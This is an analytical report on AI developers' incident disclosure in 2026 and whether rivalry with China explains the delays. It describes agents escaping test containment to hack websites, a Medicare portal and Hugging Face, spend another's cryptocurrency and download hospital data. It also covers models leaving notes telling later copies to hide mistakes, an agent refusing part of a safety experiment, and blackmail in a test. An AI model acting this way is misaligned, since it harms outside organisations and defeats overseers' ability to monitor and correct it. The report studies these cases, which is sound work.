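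Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Members of Congress tend to publish the replies they receive, so OpenAI could not have counted on confidentiality. Still, Ryan's account suggests that the company passed up a direct opportunity to mention other incidents.

### The Australian Medicare portal

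On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached any individual's records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

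An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI came across the incident in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on the 11th. The agency told Australia's cybersecurity authorities on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. The government disclosed the incident to the public on the 24th.

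Taking mid-August as the 15th, the 98 days between the incident and its publication divide roughly as follows:

- 58 days in which OpenAI had not noticed the incident
- 26 days in which OpenAI knew but had not told Australia
- 14 days in which OpenAI had sent the email but the government had not told the public

Well over half of the delay therefore passed before the incident was detected. Fear of a foreign rival could directly explain at most the remaining 40 days, and Australia could also have disclosed the incident during the last 14 of those. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

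The 26-day delay is hard to attribute to rivalry with China. Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI could have told it in confidence without informing Beijing, unless OpenAI feared a leak. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Carelessness fits the details better than planned secrecy, because a company with a careful plan to keep the breach secret would have been unlikely to announce it through a public inbox.

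The delay embarrassed OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. OpenAI's most prominent foreign rebuke over these incidents came from a friendly government.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

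The wiki incident prompted OpenAI to promise rules for deciding what to publish. It released them on 16 September, along with six previously unpublished cases. The company admitted that the lack of a system had made its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

The framework covers misalignment that OpenAI sees during training, testing and public use. It would apparently not cover a test that revealed a dangerous ability in a model that had behaved exactly as intended. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain, each case goes onto one of three tracks:

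| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to publish a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says the framework favours transparency even when the company isn't sure that an incident matters.

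The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose an incident. Its slowest track covers incidents that affect outsiders, such as the Medicare breach, even though prompt notice matters most for these. OpenAI took 26 days to email Australia, and might not have missed any deadline under the framework by doing so.

The first six cases were mostly embarrassing. An unreleased model wrote notes to its future self about owing people no obedience, and other models hid mistakes or invented data. The earliest example dates from October 2025 and went unpublished for about 11 months. Rivals could learn rather little from these cases about how far ahead OpenAI is. But a company that feared propaganda more than rivals catching up would have had good reason to withhold them, because a hostile newspaper could easily use a model's declaration that it was free of corporations and governments.

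By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Four were new that week, and OpenAI rated two of them as critical, including one in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. All four happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the delay in disclosing those three was therefore due to late detection.

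On 26 June, in one of the four cases, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that was not its own. OpenAI discovered this in September, so the detection lag was 67 to 96 days and the disclosure lag was at most about six weeks. If the 12-day target is counted from discovery, a case found in early September would have missed it by mid-October. OpenAI may have put such cases on the slowest track, or it may have been working through a backlog, since the framework was only a month old.

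The newest case on the page dates from 6 October and was public within ten days. OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which may have helped it find incidents sooner. However, this case is weak evidence that the company had become much faster, because an October count can include a recent incident only if OpenAI found it quickly. Any October incidents that OpenAI discovers only in January will lengthen the average delay.

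### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic was the first to disclose each of the four published intrusions by its models. In each, a Claude model was taking part in a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the most serious case, the model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed, and then got into a security company's database.

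Anthropic described three of the four intrusions on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. It missed the fourth in its first search of the records, found it in a later review and published a fuller assessment on 9 September. At least part of the 41-day gap between the reports was apparently due to late detection, because Anthropic couldn't have withheld an incident it hadn't yet found.

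Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it blamed the setup of the exercises more than the models, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real. Anthropic published the later account even though it was worse for the company's reputation and more useful to critics of American AI.

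Developers can take much longer to disclose problems they never thought to check for. During training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote notes telling later copies to conceal mistakes, and OpenAI's monitor took six weeks to catch it. At Anthropic, one agent declined part of a safety experiment, and others that shared its notebook then did the same. Staff didn't notice for three days because the usual measurements looked normal.

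Much less is known about Meta and Google. In August, CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that a Google model had entered the systems of three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Without dates of discovery, the lag between discovery and disclosure can't be compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

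On 10 August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, seeking OpenAI's logs and sworn testimony from both chief executives, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that both companies had replied but neither had been transparent enough. Anthropic had disclosed its incidents voluntarily but was treated much the same as OpenAI, which gives other companies a domestic reason to disclose less.

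### What outsiders found

After the researchers published their evidence about DseWiki, volunteers searched for more. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and phrases that the rogue agents used. Within days, outsiders had found at least 12 more sites, including a chemistry teacher's wiki with nearly 30 edits between May and July, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

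By 10 September the volunteers had counted 14 finds, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most were small, many had not been independently confirmed, and most could not yet be traced to any company. They suggest that the agents used many more sites than OpenAI had acknowledged, but they don't show that OpenAI knew about those sites, so they shouldn't be counted as acts of concealment.

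Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched a public archive of web activity. Between 25 May and 21 June it found three occasions on which agents that had failed to get data in the normal way probed the provider for weaknesses. The targets were a university library, an American statistics site and an Australian health agency. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of the attempts to OpenAI's agents based on their timing, targets and methods.

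These are near misses, which neither victims nor developers are likely to notice. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Transluce's earliest possible case, from November 2025, would be two months older than any incident a developer had disclosed. This is a slight overstatement, because one of OpenAI's September cases includes an example from October 2025. Transluce's main point is still correct, because a determined outsider using public data found things that the companies had not reported.

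The dataset *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies shared on condition of anonymity during an assessment in February and March 2026. It also contains 24 from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's model documentation and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic was therefore publishing examples of misbehaviour well before the Hugging Face breach, although most were less serious.

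The two anonymous incidents are a small clue to what the companies feared. Anonymity protects a company from customers, journalists and lawyers, but much less from a foreign rival that wants to know how far American AI has advanced, because the rival still learns that some leading developer has such a model. A company that asks only for its name to be left out is probably worried about its reputation or legal position.

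Ordinary incident catalogues disclosed little new information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* covers the wiki, but it draws on the researchers' report and revealed nothing that was still secret. It also records OpenAI's objection to calling the activity hacking.

The largest gap may be between what OpenAI has told affected organisations and what it has told the public. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote the company as saying that it was notifying "dozens of third parties" and that its review of old logs would take months. Its disclosure page had 19 cases in mid-October, several of which involved no outsider. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one incident can affect many organisations, but OpenAI's confidential reports still seem to outnumber its public ones. Geopolitical rivalry could explain this, but so could embarrassment or the courtesy of letting a victim fix a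 problem before announcing it.

### Does the timing fit fear of foreign rivals?

AI developers disclosed more incidents in the second half of 2026, even though the Treasury secretary was warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead and Chinese state media were already attacking American companies' motives. Between mid-July and mid-October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged intrusions into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI published most of its 19 cases within one month. If rivalry strongly discouraged disclosure, developers should have disclosed less during this period.

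This record rules out the claim that fear of China keeps American developers from admitting serious incidents at all. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that rivalry reduces disclosure. The number of incidents and the share that developers detected were probably both rising, because models had become more capable, OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring, and Hugging Face had given everyone a reason to search old records. Companies might have published even more without a foreign rival.

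Outside exposure explains the timing of these disclosures better than any change in geopolitics does. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review its older activity, which uncovered the Medicare incident. The wiki researchers' report led to OpenAI's new framework, which in turn led to the published cases. Ge similarly found that isolated governments reported more disease outbreaks once they expected someone else to reveal them. Foreign readers could see whatever OpenAI disclosed under the framework, yet the company still published far more than before.

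The order of OpenAI's disclosures also fits poorly with the idea that companies withhold incidents for fear that rivals will catch up. The Hugging Face breach revealed the most about OpenAI's technical progress, and the company admitted its part within two days of the alert. The wiki incident revealed much less progress and a good deal of carelessness, yet OpenAI reportedly withheld it for weeks. A company trying to hide its lead would have done the opposite. But three or four incidents are a poor sample, and in the Hugging Face case a victim had already gone public.

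This comparison is weaker evidence against fear of propaganda as an explanation, because the wiki was embarrassing. But the September cases, in which models were disobedient and dishonest, were also excellent material for propaganda, and OpenAI published them voluntarily. If fear of foreign propaganda was the reason for keeping the wiki quiet, it was no longer enough to prevent disclosure within two weeks of the Reuters story, even though China was no less of a rival.

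OpenAI and Anthropic operate in the same country and face the same Chinese competitors, but Anthropic was the first to disclose its four intrusions, while other people were the first to disclose OpenAI's three best-known incidents. A pressure common to both companies can't by itself explain that difference. It may come from their policies or from luck, since Anthropic's victims might have spoken first if they had understood what had happened.

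The incidents of 2026 became visible largely because AI agents had escaped containment. This evidence doesn't cover incidents that nobody outside a company has found. Developers might publish what outsiders are likely to discover and withhold dangerous test results that leave no trace outside their own machines. The withheld results would also tend to reveal the most about a company's progress, so the public record is least informative about the cases where developers should most fear helping rivals catch up.

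OpenAI knows when its officials first learned of the wiki, and the European Commission knows when OpenAI reported it. Both dates would help considerably. OpenAI also has a list of the organisations it has notified in confidence. Comparing that list with its published cases would show whether the unpublished cases reveal unusual technical progress, as the geopolitical explanation implies, or are merely unfinished, trivial or embarrassing.

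## What companies promised, what they withheld and the reasons they gave

OpenAI took weeks or months to publicly disclose some of its incidents, but it is hard to show that these delays broke a promise. The voluntary commitments that AI developers have signed since 2023 contain little about incidents and allow considerable secrecy. Developers sometimes explain why they withhold something, and their explanations are the most direct evidence available of whether they were thinking about foreign rivals.

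### What the commitments require

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish "transparency reports" on what their systems could and couldn't do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They also agreed to work towards telling governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes.

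The public reports covered only significant new releases, which excluded models still in testing, such as the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face breach. Companies also had to publish dangerous-capability results only to the extent that they themselves judged responsible.

Sixteen companies signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One of them, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the signatories' promise to be open about how they carried out their safety policies, except where openness would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that in those cases the companies should still give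 more detail to "trusted actors" such as governments.

A company that withheld information for fear of helping a Chinese laboratory could invoke either half of that exception, since helping a hostile state might increase risk and helping any competitor has a commercial cost. The company would not have to specify which half it was relying on.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, asks developers in its Hiroshima process code of conduct to work towards responsible reporting of incidents. Since February 2025 companies have been able to publish, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. The answers mostly describe procedures, so a company can complete the questionnaire without disclosing any incidents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about particular dangers under their March 2025 agreement,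 but only with each other, and the Forum has not published the full agreement.

After the incidents of summer 2026, the White House obtained another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive all the reports. None of these layers requires a company to tell the public or a government about an incident. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,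 2026).

A written procedure does not guarantee disclosure either. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that covered incident response. Four days earlier, OpenAI's agents had made their first successful edit to the German wiki, but the public did not hear about it until September. That month, Chi Onwurah, chair of a British parliamentary committee, sent the government a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements existed.

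### How well companies score on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project based at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they publish about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not simply mean that developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

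A panel of experts grades AI companies in six areas, including information sharing, for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI and Meta from the US and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba from China, received a D or D−.

Neither index measures the share of known incidents that a company publishes, but scores vary widely even among companies with the same foreign rivals. IBM and xAI, both American, are 81 points apart. IBM has less to hide because it does not train the most capable models, but xAI also scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI, which do train such models. Differences between companies appear to affect openness more than rivalry with China does.

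### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

The best-documented case of withholding concerns a measurement rather than an accident. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face breach, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. The study is close to a dangerous-capability evaluation, because AI that greatly accelerates its own development could leave people too little time to find and fix its faults.

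Anthropic gave METR a great deal of private information, including training metrics, the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In return, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

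METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) kept its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company described this as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers could therefore see how fast Anthropic was moving but had much less basis for judging whether it would speed up again.

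Anthropic's redactions mainly guard against rivals copying its work, rather than against rivals speeding up to catch it. Anthropic let METR publish the headline figure that Anthropic's research was moving at twice its earlier rate, which is a clear signal of progress. A company that mainly feared spurring its rivals on would have tried to suppress that figure too. The redactions may still have weakened the signal, because Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence.

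Anthropic had been more cautious about the headline in August, when its public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

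The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the uncertainty about it was relevant to safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Admitting this uncertainty would not have shown a competitor how to train a model. Anthropic could have left it out because it feared competitors would catch up, because it did not want to announce that it might have crossed its own threshold, or through careless editing.

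### When redactions did not matter

METR's other reviews make the November redactions look unusual. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the only redactions were details about a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of these affected the conclusions. In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents could go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where explicitly noted, no company removed anything important to the conclusions.

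Companies also let METR publish embarrassing findings about them. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and framing.

So developers tolerated criticism and accounts of misbehaviour but removed evidence about how they do research. This resembles the first of the five signs of a geopolitical cause, that companies withhold information that would help a rival more often than information that would only embarrass them. But there were only three or four reviews, and they covered different questions. Unlike a study of misbehaving agents, a study of research speed has to rely on trade secrets, so heavier redaction would be normal even if Anthropic had become no more secretive. Competition with domestic rivals could also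 explain the pattern.

### Did "other AI developers" mean foreign ones?

Anthropic did not mention China or any foreign company when it explained the redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published three weeks before METR's assessment, gave two general reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Malicious actors include foreign government hackers, but the November explanation was about developers.

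On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report or a justification for each redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

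Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

White could have avoided that criticism by mentioning China. A parliamentary committee in an allied country would probably have found national security a more respectable reason than commercial advantage, and the claim would have been hard to disprove. The reason White gave is more believable because it made Anthropic look worse than that alternative would have. "Other AI developers" probably meant all competitors, most obviously OpenAI and Google, because they are closest to Anthropic in ability and sell to the same customers.

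Chinese developers are surely included as well. Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, so it would almost certainly care about Chinese companies reading its training data. But it seems Anthropic would not have published more without them, because OpenAI and Google could still have read the report.

Companies may also have a safety reason for secrecy that has little to do with either kind of rivalry. White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". Someone who believes the whole industry is moving too fast might withhold research methods to avoid speeding it up. That belief is convenient for a company that also profits from the secrecy, but it may be sincere.

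Anthropic's refusal to the committee is weak evidence about which rival it had in mind, because a leaked copy would reach all of them. Its answer to the request for a confidential copy should be more useful, because a company worried only about publication ought to accept, given suitable protection. If Anthropic still refuses, it either expects the committee to leak the evidence or does not want Parliament to examine it. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, so it has already accepted in principle that trusted bodies should see more than the public does.

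### Limits on publication at Google and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might benefit competitors, or that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. One former scientist complained that DeepMind now cared "more about product and less about getting research results out".

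The rival in this account is OpenAI, and part of the motive is to avoid embarrassment. A paper showing that Gemini was less safe than GPT-4 might put off a customer choosing between the two American products, but it would not give a Chinese laboratory a research idea to pursue.

Google was also slow to publish safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025. The usual safety documentation began to appear about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google's reason depended on what counts as a release, and the 2023 promise to report on public releases has the same weakness.

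In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of discussions about its technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. According to its sources, executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

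This was an ordinary security breach, not an incident caused by an AI system, but accounts of it offer a rare record of executives deciding whether to disclose something. The executives apparently saw foreign involvement as a reason to report a breach to the authorities, not to hide it. They may have reasoned differently about telling the public, since an announcement would have revealed OpenAI's weak security to foreign intelligence services, but the reported reasons do not include that concern.

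### Warnings and accusations that helped the company making them

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 helped defenders, who could begin repairing the flaws the model had found, and it was also excellent publicity. Sam Altman, a competitor with an interest in belittling the announcement, called it fear-based marketing. His remark shows that a rival noticed the commercial benefit, but not that this benefit was Anthropic's motive.

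*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the title of one analysis, suggests how large an advance the model was. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were "research-sensitive". Outside reviewers received more detail. As in November, Anthropic announced its progress but withheld the methods behind it. It would not have made the announcement if its main fear had been that China would learn of its lead.

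In other disclosures, companies blamed China. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September, about two months earlier. The report was embarrassing because the attackers had tricked Claude into helping by pretending to work for a security company, but it also presented Anthropic as having caught a foreign government's hackers.

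Anthropic had published a similar case of criminal misuse in August 2025, in which an extortionist used Claude against at least 17 organisations. OpenAI's misuse reports began in February 2024 with state-linked groups and have since covered ordinary scammers too. Misuse by Chinese hackers may attract more attention in Washington, but there is no sign that companies publish it and withhold other cases, though published cases alone can't rule that out.

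Disclosure differs more clearly between misuse and misalignment. OpenAI was publishing reports of misuse more than two and a half years before it adopted a system for disclosing misalignment in its own models. Companies seem more willing to report an incident when an outsider is to blame, whether a Chinese hacker or a domestic fraudster. Some of the gap must also reflect technical progress, because models in early 2024 could do much less on their own.

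In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is Anthropic's most overtly geopolitical disclosure, because the company used it to argue for export controls, which it already supported. It was also an admission that Anthropic had failed to stop thousands of fake accounts. The episode would have been awkward to publish as a failure of account security, but blaming Chinese competitors let Anthropic present it as a reason for export controls.

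Copying of this kind is not a safety incident, but the case suggests that rivalry can encourage disclosure when the rival is at fault. A count of published incidents could rise for this reason without companies becoming more open about their own mistakes.

### How rivals respond to signs of progress

Anthropic's stated fear that information would accelerate other developers is reasonable. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem began within days of a rumour, and the evidence of a direct response is better in some commercial cases. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman praised it and said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed other projects to focus on improving ChatGPT.

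OpenAI therefore reacted in much the same way to progress by a Chinese rival and an American one. Both cases involved finished products that competitors could try. A safety warning gives rivals far less information, and there is no public case of a developer changing its research plans because of one. A warning could still plausibly lead rivals to pursue the same research, but the evidence for this comes from reactions to other kinds of news.

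If companies react this strongly to each other's products, a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous result has good reason to consider its competitors. It has no special reason to focus on foreign competitors unless they would react faster or do more damage than domestic ones.

### What insiders have said

No one appears to have published a survey asking AI company staff whether fear of foreign rivals keeps incidents secret. The closest equivalent is the 2025 interview study of self-driving car companies, which were reluctant to share crash data for commercial reasons. For frontier developers, there are only scattered statements by current and former employees, mostly about research papers rather than incidents.

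Current and former employees give rather mundane explanations. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Another former OpenAI employee, who worked on policy, said that publishing had come to require more approvals and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. That would hold back reports of safety incidents in particular, since a company often discovers a problem long before it has a fix. Researchers at Anthropic said they were largely free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

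A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that important findings tended to spread informally. Such sharing probably helps laboratories in the same city far more than laboratories in Beijing. If so, leaving a safety result unpublished may keep it from Chinese developers more effectively than from American ones, even if nobody intended that.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. They wrote that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from speaking. The signatories were campaigning for whistleblower protection, so they had reason to stress the causes of non-disclosure that it would address.

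The best-known insider who did talk about China complained of too little secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024, said he had warned its board that foreign spies could steal its secrets. He said the human resources department told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. OpenAI disputed his account. If it is even roughly accurate, fear of China did not strongly influence the company's habits at the time, although the government and the industry have since become much more preoccupied with China.

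According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives are unlikely to publish a warning they dismissed because they thought it unimportant or inconvenient, whether or not they are worried about a foreign rival.

A company that discloses a problem can also face criticism at home. When Anthropic reported in May 2025 that a Claude model had used blackmail in a test, many headlines treated this as a defect specific to Claude. Other developers' models later behaved similarly in similar tests. A competitor that saw the coverage would have learned that the first company to publish gets most of the blame.

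Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since a company can cite China to avoid admitting embarrassment, or leave China out to avoid sounding alarmist. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competition with China when asking the government for something. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of state laws could weaken America's lead over China, and Anthropic has cited Chinese progress in its case for export controls. Although it would have been an easy excuse, neither company has publicly cited that competition to explain why it withheld a particular incident or test result.

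## How state media and governments use a rival country's AI failures

Even if American developers don't cite China to explain their silence, they might have good reason to fear how Chinese officials and state media would use an admission. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gave those officials and outlets plenty of material.

### Eight Chinese articles about American incidents

Chinese state outlets were still writing about the breach three months later. Eight of their articles, published between 26 July and 11 October, show the range of ways they covered it. The articles aren't a random sample, so the proportions among them are weak evidence about the coverage as a whole.

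The Chinese edition of Global Times relayed a Reuters investigation in *史无前例！美国出现人工智能失控事故，更多内幕曝光* ("Unprecedented! AI loss-of-control accident in the US, more inside details revealed") (环球时报, 2026). China Daily's *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026) covered the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack. Beijing Review, an English-language weekly, argued for global rules in *Who's watching the machines?* (杨, 2026).

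On 9 August, Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) grouped together intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. The Sanlihe studio published a commentary the same day, *美国AI频频翻车，智能体自主攻击隐患浮上水面* (许, 2026), whose title translates in part as "American AI keeps failing".

Three later articles had a calmer tone. Xinhua's Chinese service summarised a United Nations panel's assessment of the breach in *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件* (尚, 2026). Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper of China's science ministry, reported in *OpenAI失控智能体曾找中国大模型“帮忙”* (2026) that the agents had asked several Chinese models whether their hacking would satisfy the test. The broadcaster CCTV surveyed the year's accidents in *从失控入侵到擅自行动，人工智能为何频频“闯祸”？* (王, 张 and 唐, 2026).

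| Outlet and date | Event | Source of the facts | Blame | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times, 26 July | Hugging Face breach | Reuters | OpenAI's slow detection; rigid American guardrails | Doubts about American safety procedures |
| China Daily, 27 July | Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model | Hugging Face; Chinese experts | Closed American models that refused to help | The world benefits from Chinese open-source AI |
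| Beijing Review, 3 August | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | An industry that puts speed before safety | Global rules and cooperation |
| Xinhua (English), 9 August | Intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models | The companies; the UK's AI Security Institute; Western academics | Technical errors; possibly commercial hype | Stronger regulation |
| Sanlihe, 9 August | British tests; the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions | The UK's AI Security Institute; the companies | A race between American companies | Banks and hospitals can't trust uncontrollable cloud models |
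| Xinhua (Chinese), 21 September | Hugging Face breach | United Nations panel | Misalignment | More attention and money for managing risk |
| Science and Technology Daily, 27 September | The agents' requests to Chinese models | The New York Times; the American company Parse | None | None |
| CCTV, 11 October | Several incidents, including a new one at OpenAI | OpenAI; the UK's AI Security Institute; a Chinese government researcher | Autonomous agents; too little spending on safety | Better tracking of agents in China |

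Companies, officials or journalists elsewhere had already made public every incident that the eight reported. The most damaging material in Global Times came from Reuters, which had learned that the attack went on for days and that OpenAI did not realise until about 20 July that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI had not published that timeline, so Reuters could present the delay as a revelation, and the story reached Chinese readers anyway.

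Russian coverage in the same period was similar to coverage elsewhere. Vedomosti's *Взломавший Hugging Face агент OpenAI совершал атаки в течение нескольких дней* (2026) reported on 25 July that OpenAI's agent had been carrying out attacks for days without the company noticing, but the newspaper is a private business title, not a state outlet. The agency PRIME, which belongs to a state media group, ran a story accusing Chinese developers of hiding their test results. Two articles can't show a pattern, but PRIME was evidently willing to publicise the failings of a friendly country's companies.

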